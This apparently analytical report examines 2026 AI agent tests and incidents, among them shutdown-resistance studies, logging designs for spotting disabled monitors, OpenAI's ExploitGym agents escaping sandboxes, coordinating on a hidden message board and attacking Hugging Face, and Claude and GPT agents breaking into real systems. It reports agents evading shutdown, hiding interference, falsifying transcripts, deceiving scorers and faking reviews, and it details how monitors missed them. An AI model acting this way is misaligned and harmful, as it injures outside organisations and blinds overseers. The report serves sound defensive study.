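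Palisade's explanation is closer to Rajamanoharan and Nanda's than headlines about a "survival drive" suggest. According to Live Science, Palisade thinks the most likely cause is that reinforcement learning taught some models to put completing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also describe a model trying to complete its task, and neither explanation requires the model to value its own existence.

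But ambiguity can't explain everything. The system prompt in the o4-mini test asked the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", so it was clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. In the discussion below the DeepMind post, one reader compares this to a math quiz where the teacher has told you to let someone take your pen if they come for it. Few people would hide the pen. A member of the DeepMind team replies that an escape room is a better comparison, because a player who hears that taking a key will end the game early may assume the warning is part of the puzzle. The reasoning in Gemini's transcripts supports that explanation for Gemini, but we can't assume the same explanation applies to o4-mini.

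Another reader objects that an agent that disables a shutdown script so it can finish its task is showing what theorists call instrumental convergence. Avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals may all do it. On this view, a prompt that stops the behavior shows only that the model gave more weight to the instruction. The DeepMind side replies that the problem is manageable if developers can reliably override a goal with a sentence, whereas a goal that a model carries from one task to the next would be much more dangerous. The shutdown tests can't settle this disagreement, because the model gets its goal from the prompt in every run.

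Thorstad argues that the results only weakly support claims about catastrophe because the task involved no serious harm, it was a single task, and the interference came largely from Grok 4. The first two points are fair. The third holds when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the user's message, where o3 and GPT-5 nearly always complied. But o4-mini also interfered after an instruction to allow shutdown, at a rate of 23%.

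An agent may disable an oversight component because it is in the way, and an instruction that seems clear to the person who wrote it may not prevent this. Rajamanoharan and Nanda class the behavior as a risk of accidents, and they don't claim that their wording of the instruction would work elsewhere. This classification affects which remedy testers choose, but not whether the component still works.

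### Results on later models

Newer experiments have produced mixed results. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, from researchers at two University of California campuses, describes an experiment that placed models in a fictional company where doing the assigned work properly would lead to another model's shutdown. It reports that all eight models tested acted to protect themselves or the other model, and that some changed system settings to disable a shutdown process. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being shut down*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of runs when it knew of another model, and in 1% when it didn't.

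*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found a similar increase with different models. Mentioning a peer raised the self-preservation rate from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash.

These results are harder to explain by a conflict over the task. Dawn Song, who led the California research, told Kahn that the prompts contained nothing about the importance of completing the goal. But the agents read documents describing their history with the other model, which may have cued them to play a loyal colleague. The researchers list role-playing among several possible causes and don't claim to know which is right.

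In *Gram*, Google DeepMind researchers Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) tested Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them an incentive for sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs, and the rate fell close to zero when the researchers made the environments more realistic and removed nudges. Kahn describes earlier DeepMind work that reached a similar conclusion about prompts that stress the goal. A high rate in one scenario therefore shows that a model can misbehave under those conditions, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would do so in real use.

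A state check can't distinguish interference that an agent reports from interference that it hides. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recorded both in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In their simulation, an agent working at an AI company has to help run an invented experiment that, according to the company's messages, it has already objected to. They ran each of 12 models 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid it in 11. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 runs and told the team every time. Both agents exceeded their authority, but the team could correct Claude Opus 4.6's changes straight away. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures because they had searched for scenarios that produced such failures, partly by trying them on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

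### Telling a disabled component from a crashed one

Palisade built its marker file for one script. A logger in an ordinary test may stop for many reasons, so testers need several records to narrow down the cause.

The simplest way to detect that a shutdown or monitoring component has stopped is a heartbeat, a short signal that the component sends at fixed intervals to a receiver outside the sandbox. The receiver's log shows when the signals stopped, to within one interval, even if everything in the sandbox is lost. A second heartbeat from an unrelated process helps locate the fault, because if both stop together, the machine or the network has probably failed.

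Gaps in the event schema's sequence numbers show that entries were deleted from the middle of a log. Deleting the last entries leaves no gap, so each heartbeat should also include the number of the latest entry. If a heartbeat included the number 900 but the log file ends at entry 870, the receiver can detect that entries are missing.

Testers should also compare the log with a copy kept where the agent can't write. If the sandbox copy later differs from the one outside, something altered it. If both lack an entry, the logger never recorded it or lost it before sending.

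These checks would not catch a logger that keeps running but records less because somebody changed its settings. The snapshots taken before and after the run should therefore include the logger's configuration, program file and permissions. Testers should also check these during the run, in case the agent changes them and then restores them. In Lynch and colleagues' main example, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the data meant for a training job. The job finished normally and its logs showed success, although the experiment had not taken place. Comparing the data with the approved version would have exposed the change. Testers can also trigger a harmless event at an unannounced time and check that it appears in the outside copy of the log.

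The table shows the typical pattern for five causes.

| Cause | Heartbeat | Entry numbers in the sandbox | Outside copy | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The logger crashes | Stops | End without a gap | Matches | Unchanged |
| The network fails | Stops, may resume | No gap | Lacks entries | Unchanged |
| The agent deletes entries | Continues | Gap, or a total lower than the heartbeat's | Has more entries | Unchanged |
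| The agent narrows what the logger records | Continues | No gap | Matches | Changed |
| The agent stops the logger | Stops | End without a gap | Matches | May be unchanged |

The first and last rows can be identical. A crash and a deliberate stop differ in how the process ended. Because the kernel handles the end of a process, a recorder in the host's kernel can capture whether the logger failed by itself, the kernel ended it to free memory, or another process ended it, and which process did so.

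### When a logger stops

Suppose an agent has to build a large program in a container with four gigabytes of memory, and a logger in the same container uses 600 megabytes of it. The logger sends a heartbeat every five seconds, but none arrives after 10:14:05. The log ends at entry 20,317, the copy kept outside the container matches it, and the configuration is unchanged.

The build may have used up the memory, causing the kernel to kill the logger to free some. The agent would then have caused the loss without touching the logger. The AgentCgroup measurements showed that builds and tests do cause sharp bursts of memory use.

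The agent may also have seen the build fail for lack of memory, listed the running processes and ended the largest one it didn't recognize. Or it may have read a file explaining that the logger reported its actions, and ended the logger for that reason. In both cases, the kernel record would rule out the accident, because it would show that a process descended from the agent's shell ended the logger. But the record could look exactly the same whether the agent was careless or wanted to avoid monitoring.

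The transcript might help show why an agent disabled a logger. If the agent never opened a file about the logger, it may not have known what the logger was. If it wrote about avoiding being recorded, that is evidence of a motive, though Lynch and colleagues treat such written reasoning with caution.

Comparing runs would give more convincing evidence of why the agent ended the logger. The testers could replace the logger with a process that uses the same amount of memory but has nothing to do with oversight, such as a cache, and repeat the task many times. If the agent ends the cache just as often, it was probably trying to free memory. They could also put the logger back and give the container plenty of memory. If the agent still ended the logger, a need for memory would no longer explain it.

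## OpenAI's ExploitGym runs of 2026: what the sensors recorded and missed

The tests described so far mostly study agents one at a time. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents at once on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board, and that about 700 of those took part, without any person telling them to, in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR, a research organization that tests AI models, each reconstructed the events from different records.

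OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, with tools such as a shell and Python, and controlled the container's network access separately. The containers had no direct route to the internet. Agents installed software through Artifactory, a commercial package service that OpenAI hosted on its own network, and many runs shared one Artifactory credential. OpenAI had also switched off the classifiers that stop its public products from helping with cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

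The program under attack ran in a separate container. Each agent was instructed to use one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. SandboxEscapeBench had allowed its agents to do anything necessary, so the ExploitGym runs are better evidence of whether agents respect an explicit limit, although OpenAI hadn't designed them to test that.

### How a package service became an exit and a message board

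A package service has to reach the internet to fetch software, and it keeps copies in a store that every sandbox can read. Agents used flaws in the service to make it fetch things other than packages, which gave them a way out of the sandbox. They also used the store as a message board, leaving short notes for other agents to find. The first message board didn't depend on a flaw, because the shared credential already let agents write to the store.

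The board began on May 12, when an agent in a training run had a broken task that required a file it couldn't reach. The agent reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, so it left a note asking for it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began to write their own. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the service, partly by using information from the board.

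Most of the recorders described in the first section would have captured only fragments of this. A firewall around a sandbox would log a connection to the package service, but every software installation makes the same connection. A system trace of one container might include the command that stored a note, but the effect came later, in another container, when a second agent read the note and changed its plan. The runs also shared a credential, so the service could not use it to tell them apart.

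The best evidence was in the service's own store. On July 20, OpenAI copied the part that served as the main board, which held about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files that agents had sent each other. From a first inspection of the rest, Wijk and colleagues judged that under 5% came from ordinary package use. OpenAI describes no alarm that monitored these entries, though a simple limit on how many entries one run may create could have triggered one without anyone having to understand the messages.

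### The signals in order

The table lists the signals that could have alerted OpenAI to a problem, with times in UTC. The information comes from OpenAI's technical report unless another source is cited.

| Date | Signal | Where it appeared | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Message-board activity and forbidden internet access | An internal team noticed both | OpenAI describes no wider response |
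| June 27 | A port sweep, in which a program tries many network addresses to find services that answer | Cybersecurity monitoring tool | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| July 4–5 | The package service failed under heavy agent activity | Outage, then an alert | Staff found that agents had administrator access, and rebuilt the service |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reached the public internet again | Records that OpenAI examined later | No reported alert |
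| July 9 | An agent outside its container tried to reach the internet | Network controls, which refused the connection | No reported alert; the agent got out through the package service |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security telemetry | Hugging Face shut them out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by AI agents | Public announcement | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
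| July 19, 12:03 | Unusual requests involving identities and access rights | Cybersecurity monitoring tool | Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| July 20 | Credentials that both companies had found | Comparison of the two investigations | OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

The June 27 alert led staff to investigate, and they found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other machines. But they advised that the run didn't have to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the board or what it meant when the service failed a week later.

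On July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and rebuilt it. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. These steps dealt with the flaws agents had exploited, but a container could still create entries in the store with the basic permissions it needed to install packages. Agents set up a new board on July 8. They had already regained internet access that morning through a different flaw, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

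OpenAI reports no further alert for eleven and a half days. The refused connection on July 9 was probably the best chance to detect the escape. The agent had gained root access in the virtual machine that surrounded its container, then tried to connect directly to the internet. Connections fail for many harmless reasons, but an agent shouldn't have been running commands in that virtual machine at all, so a rule that flagged refused connections originating there would have produced few false alarms.

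The alert on July 19 came from a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. In the five and a half hours before staff began stopping the runs, agents gained root access on a host machine and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. They also created a new administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent captured a flag by solving its task as intended.

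Part of the July 19 attack also depended on secret key material that earlier agents had left in the package service's store. Agents running a different internal model found it and used it to regain administrator access, without needing a scheduled job or a hidden program. Comparing one sandbox before and after a run would miss this kind of persistence, because the key material was stored in a service outside every sandbox. During the clean-up, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

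OpenAI learned of its part in the Hugging Face attack almost by chance. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), drawing on a conference talk by OpenAI, recounts that the company asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials OpenAI had found during its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them after the attack. OpenAI adds that Hugging Face's records also contained the address of OpenAI's package service and an outside account that the agents had used for storage.

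### Hugging Face's record of the same days

Hugging Face detected the attack first, although it had much less information about who was behind it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort its security telemetry, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. The agents moved through its systems over a weekend. The company later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

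On July 27, Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction of the intrusion. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 groups, from the early hours of July 9 to the afternoon of July 13. According to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the actions, or 44%, took place on July 11. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. Hugging Face explains that these failures helped hide the route that worked (quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*).

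The reconstruction depended on logs that Hugging Face was lucky to find. The agents had taken over a sandbox that belonged to a customer of another company and used it as a base. While Hugging Face was shutting them out, it recovered some of their logs from that base and matched these with its own. The total of 17,600 therefore counts only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and nobody knows how many are missing. Other evidence was scattered across the internet, and HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* analyzes more than 500 items that agents left in public repositories.

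Hugging Face first sent the logs to commercial language models, which refused to analyze them because they contained real attack commands. The company then switched to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, on its own machines. Marchand and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale. Testers who plan to use a language model to review escape attempts should check in advance that the model will analyze them.

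The reconstruction was good on actions but weaker on the agents behind them. Its summary refers throughout to "the agent", but OpenAI's records later showed there were hundreds. Much of the activity came through the same outside base, which would have made it hard to count separate agents.

Hugging Face reasonably inferred that the agent wanted to steal solutions to the test, but the agents' written reasoning suggests that more of them were mainly interested in the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had a language model tag the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 showed an interest in how the scorer worked and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for roughly 60%, and solutions or attempts for roughly 30%. The split is approximate because the investigators didn't check the tags closely and thought the two motives often overlapped.

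The reconstruction showed that every destructive request the agents sent to the cloud provider included a setting to simulate the action without carrying it out, according to a Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune. A log that recorded only the name of each request would have listed these as attempts to destroy something, so logs need to include the settings as well.

### METR's inquiry into the transcripts

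Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000, and could remove confidential details from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

The two main sources were the copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a highly persistent research model that OpenAI hadn't intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its usual cyber safeguards removed.

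The combined record showed causes that a single transcript would have hidden. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had at some point received work that traced back to one coordinating agent. Some agents also risked their own tasks to help others. For example, agents near the end of their runs left scripts that reported on the grading process after the agents had submitted their answers. The event schema's rule about processes that outlive the final answer would flag these scripts, but someone would have to read the board to understand their purpose.

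The reasoning is also evidence of what the agents knew. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. A few held back for ethical reasons, including one that refused to take part. But of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it.

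The evidence has several gaps:

- OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for the board's location, so an agent that took part through another channel could be missing.
- The investigators traced 100 random messages back to their authors. From this they estimate that their transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a little over 90% of the activity itself. Container resets had erased parts of some transcripts, and others ended early.
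- Individual actions had no timestamps. The team estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied.
- The inquiry covered June 26 to July 13. The team read only one transcript from before the service was rebuilt and none from the July 19 attack.

The investigators also couldn't explain why many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on July 12. They suspect that an outside process ended the runs. The cause matters because the attack declined sharply afterward, and OpenAI doesn't describe any safeguard that stopped it. A record of how each run ended would settle the question, and the same kind of record would explain why a logger stopped.

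A more serious weakness is that AI agents did most of the reading. The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, far too long for three people to read, so the team gave the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These analysis agents made mistakes, and one missed a large amount of data it needed for a chart. They also tended to accept the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an analysis agent described a deceptive action without clearly calling it deceptive. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

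The figure of about 1,200 agents is more reliable than the figure of about 700 attackers or the findings on motive, because it fits the 1,196 transcripts that a plain text search returned. The attacker figure appears to depend more on a model's judgment about what counts as taking part, and the findings on motive depend almost entirely on such judgment.

### Whether the transcripts can be trusted

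Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reached its graders and monitors.

Both statements can be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators. OpenAI doesn't say which record the monitors read. The investigators guess that a model checking the agents' methods would have read transcripts like the ones they received, some of which contained false output. If so, OpenAI's claim can't be literally true of those transcripts.

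OpenAI may instead mean that the false passages changed no grade or alert. Its version of ExploitGym didn't use a model to check how agents obtained their flags, so grading didn't depend on the transcripts. The false passages that investigators found were small, obvious tests, though the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. The published evidence supports this narrower claim, but it doesn't show that the logs were intact.

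Even if testers store a transcript outside the sandbox, it contains output produced inside. A system trace could expose false output, but some of these agents had already broken out of their containers, so a recorder one layer outside the container might not have been safe either.

The agents' reasoning was more informative than their output. OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues both found that agents wrote openly about trying to deceive the scorer, but testers can't assume that future models will be as open.

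### What made the agents look for a way out

Tasks that may have been impossible were a large part of the cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. If these are counts of different tasks, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

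(0.93 ÷ 198) / (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An impossible task doesn't necessarily make an agent 47 times as willing to cheat, because an agent that solves its task stops, while one that can't has more time to explore and find the board. But for a tester the result is similar, because broken tasks produced most of the pressure to look elsewhere.

The number of impossible tasks may be higher than 198. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, can't be attacked through the intended flaw. That estimate may be too high, or agents may have obtained correct flags for some of these tasks by other routes, which the grading would have counted as solutions. A working reference solution for every task, like the ones in SandboxEscapeBench, would have identified the doubtful cases before any agent started.

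OpenAI gave the agents different amounts of reasoning effort, some far above what its products allow, and found that participation in the board varied with effort. It concludes that the longer a model could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and end up on the board. That could happen even if the chance of probing in any given hour stayed the same, because a longer run has more hours. OpenAI's report charts the results but doesn't give rates per hour or per token, which would show whether agents that could work longer also probed at a higher rate.

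The research model's training also played a part. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and some of that training took place while the earlier message board was active. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs, it found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, while serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. Training had rewarded behavior that nobody was watching for, as in the earlier example of the post with the wrong time.

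After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, using a production system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) could reduce the rate to less than 1% of the baseline. OpenAI attributes this to the ChatGPT harness in one passage of its report and to the harness from Codex, its coding product, in another.

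This is a large reduction, but OpenAI doesn't give the baseline, the number of runs or the separate effects of the prompt and the harness. Demonstrating a reduction this large takes many runs. If the baseline was 50%, for example, testers would need about 600 runs with no attack to be 95% confident that the new rate is below 0.5%. It is also unclear whether the tests included an active message board, which had drawn in many agents in July.

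The set-up that brings out a model's full cyber ability also seems to bring out the most attacks on the surrounding systems. A test with production settings would be safer and closer to ordinary use, but it could make these attacks too rare to observe.

### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI first removed the exit by taking Artifactory out of the research container system entirely. It now requires risky code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control. High-risk runs may use only a cached internet service, and only where their work needs it. This is a much smaller opening, but runs still share the service, so its log needs to identify the run behind each request, and OpenAI should test whether one run can leave anything there for another to read.

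OpenAI is also adding host sensors to detect privilege escalation. These would be well suited to events like those of July 9 and July 19, when agents gained root access outside their containers. But on July 19 the agents also obtained credentials for the existing monitoring tool's sensors, though OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them. New sensors should send their data to a system whose credentials aren't stored anywhere in the research environment.

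A common baseline for logging the control system would cover changes to identities, networks and cloud resources. This kind of signal raised the alarm on July 19, so the plan extends something that worked. It would have done little about the board, because agents exchanged messages there through ordinary use of a permitted service. OpenAI plans to isolate, restrict or replace such services, and recording what each run stores in them is just as important.

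**Decoys**, which OpenAI calls deception-based tripwires, suit this case especially well because the agents searched widely for credentials and tried many that they found. If OpenAI had planted a fake credential in the package service's store, any attempt to use it would have been strong evidence that an agent had gone outside its task. Decoys work less well inside the target of a cyber test, because searching there is part of the assignment. Agents that share notes might also warn each other about a decoy, so testers would need several kinds and should act on the first alarm.

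OpenAI is building tools to stop every run of a particular evaluation more quickly. It also has a new rule for alerts from its monitoring of the models' reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. Had the rule applied to the July 19 alert, staff would have been expected to pause the activity at about 12:33, two hours before agents read the stored secrets.

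The rule might not have changed the outcome on June 27, when staff understood what the agents were doing and decided that it didn't justify stopping the run. OpenAI's planned list of escalation triggers is more relevant to that mistake. It includes attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between runs, both of which staff had found in June. The list will help only if it requires a pause in such cases instead of leaving the decision to whoever is on call.

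### The claim about earlier detection

OpenAI says its current monitoring of model reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Its technical report doesn't describe a test of this claim, and the METR inquiry didn't examine OpenAI's remedies.

The claim is plausible, because a monitor that read the agents' messages and reasoning would have had plenty to flag in time. Agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on July 11, so the page would have had to come before 04:38 on July 10. By then, agents had had internet access for more than two days. The main board's first message came late on July 8, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages and many had written excitedly in their reasoning about finding each other.

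It is less clear how many other alarms the same monitor would have raised. OpenAI had told these agents to attack software, so their reasoning was full of plans to break into things. With 20,000 agents, a false alarm in one run in a thousand would produce 20 unnecessary alerts. OpenAI also improved its methods for finding this behavior after studying the incident, and a monitor adjusted with those events in mind would be expected to recognize them.

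OpenAI could test the claim with existing records by running the monitor on the July transcripts in their original order, mixed with transcripts from other cyber evaluations that nobody had used to adjust it. The test would show when the monitor sent its first correct page and how many false ones came before it. Even a good result would not test what OpenAI's staff decide to do after a page, which matters because the June 27 alert had reached them two weeks before the breach.

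## Tests connected to the real internet: Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's agents had to exploit flaws in a package service to reach the internet, but in two other sets of tests in 2026, the connection was already open. It was left open by mistake in tests that Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity evaluations, provided to Anthropic, while AISI opened it on purpose. Agents attacked real organizations or people in both cases, and the testers discovered the attacks in very different ways.

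### A connection left open by mistake

Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have had internet access. It found six in which a model had broken into real systems. Four of the six affected the same organization, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

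All six runs were capture-the-flag tasks. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. In fact, the machines had internet access without either company knowing, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name online. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.

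Claude Mythos 5 found a fictional company's instructions for new developers, which told them to install a package that didn't exist. The model published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. This was a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that the target is likely to install. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into that company's infrastructure.

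The third, an internal research model, couldn't reach its fictional target either. It scanned about 9,000 targets online and broke into one company's web application.

The July count did not include a fourth incident, which Anthropic reported later. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. This brings the total to seven runs and moves the earliest known incident from April back to January.

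### How the models reacted to signs that the targets were real

Anthropic studied the first three incidents further by resampling, which means restarting a model from a chosen point in the transcript, sometimes with edited evidence, to see whether it acts differently.

| Model | Reaction during the incident | What resampling added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognized in all four runs that the company was real, and continued | It attacked significantly less often when the transcript contained clues that nobody had authorized the attack |
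| Claude Mythos 5 | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided that it was simulated | Stronger signs of reality made little difference; it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Concluded that its target was real, and stopped | It continued the attack in most of the reruns |

In July, Anthropic pointed out that only its newest model had stopped, and said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. It also warned that three incidents weren't a controlled comparison. The warning was justified, because the resampling suggests the newest model stopped partly by luck.

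Anthropic also changed its explanation. Its July account attributed the attacks largely to the models' false belief that everything within reach was simulated. In its later assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote. It now says the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were reckless in pursuing the task.

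Mythos 5's reasoning shows why Anthropic changed its mind. The model wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because it didn't recognize the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates and partly because the date was in 2026. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same tool outputs one at a time, without the earlier context, and those copies were much more likely to judge the system real.

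That comparison isn't conclusive, since removing the context also removed the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access, which had given the original model a fair reason to doubt what it saw. The resampling is better evidence of recklessness, because edits that made the environment look more real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often but didn't meaningfully change its actions.

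### What the logs could have shown

Anthropic says it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, so some network logs apparently existed. It doesn't describe their contents or mention any alarm. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions. Only PyPI's defenses are known to have reacted at the time, by automatically removing the package.

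A boundary log should have made this easy to detect, because every successful outbound connection is a fault in a test that is supposed to have no internet access, whatever the connection's purpose. An alarm on the first connection would have caused few false alerts, and the testers would have had time to respond, since each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Instead, Anthropic found the evidence by searching transcripts after the runs, about seven months later for the January run.

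The first search also depended on knowing which runs could have had internet access. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have had access, which Anthropic discovered only in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%) for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

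A transcript search can still miss anything a script didn't print. Comparing the runs with firewall records would provide an independent check, if Irregular kept them for the whole period. Anthropic doesn't report making this comparison.

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three main incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught them. A monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody could be harmed. A firewall rule applies regardless of the agent's explanation, so it is worth keeping one even when a language model reads every transcript.

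METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information.

OpenAI (2026) reports that its models also reached the internet in Irregular's environment after a prompt had told them they couldn't. One model exploited a real website whose address matched the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials for operating the site. According to OpenAI, Irregular has also reported related incidents involving other labs in the same environment. Developers that rely on the same contractor's assurance can therefore share a fault without any of them noticing it.

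### A connection opened on purpose

AISI's incident began on July 25, while the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for attack exercises. It tested seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as OpenAI had for ExploitGym. The agents worked in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems.

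In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found a project it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It submitted a pull request (a proposed change to the project's code) and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent used a second account to post a favorable review. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to delay that review so the review would seem independent.

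The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. But one outsider ran the code, and the agent briefly had access to the environment it ran in. The outsider had suspected the code was malicious and isolated that environment, which prevented a worse outcome.

AISI detected the activity on the morning of July 28, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff started reviewing the agent's work within minutes and found the pull request. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

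The response was quick, but some of the behavior had begun up to three days earlier. The agent had used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions, and without those restrictions its traffic might have looked routine. AISI acknowledges that it relied on general security monitoring and had no monitor built to watch the evaluation in real time.

An alarm for any outbound traffic would have been enough in Irregular's environment, while AISI had the harder task of distinguishing permitted internet use from forbidden use. Even so, the traffic from Irregular's environment went unnoticed for months because everyone believed it was impossible and nobody was looking for it.

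Willison was surprised that AISI had run these agents without any network sandboxing, and found the attacks entirely unsurprising given that the safety filters were also off. AISI accepts much of this criticism. It says it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. Three weeks before the incident, AISI had published an exercise in which it used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform. Such a search is unlikely to flag a connection that the testers opened deliberately.

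### How AISI arrived at 19 actions

The prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it didn't specify how they could use the internet. According to OpenAI, AISI classified two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol as unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the range and weren't needed to complete the task. Downloading a tool was therefore acceptable, but registering an account with an outside service to get into the range was not.

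AISI applied this distinction after the runs, using automated scans of the transcripts and manual review. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs.

The number of affected runs is more useful than the number of actions, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. But even the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub inviting others on the same challenge to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In its one affected run, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Deleting each sandbox between runs couldn't prevent this reuse, because the material was on the open internet.

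In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going outside the intended scope. That probably increased the rate of overstepping, as impossible tasks did in OpenAI's ExploitGym runs. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

AISI later searched its older evaluations for similar behavior. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts containing close to four million messages.

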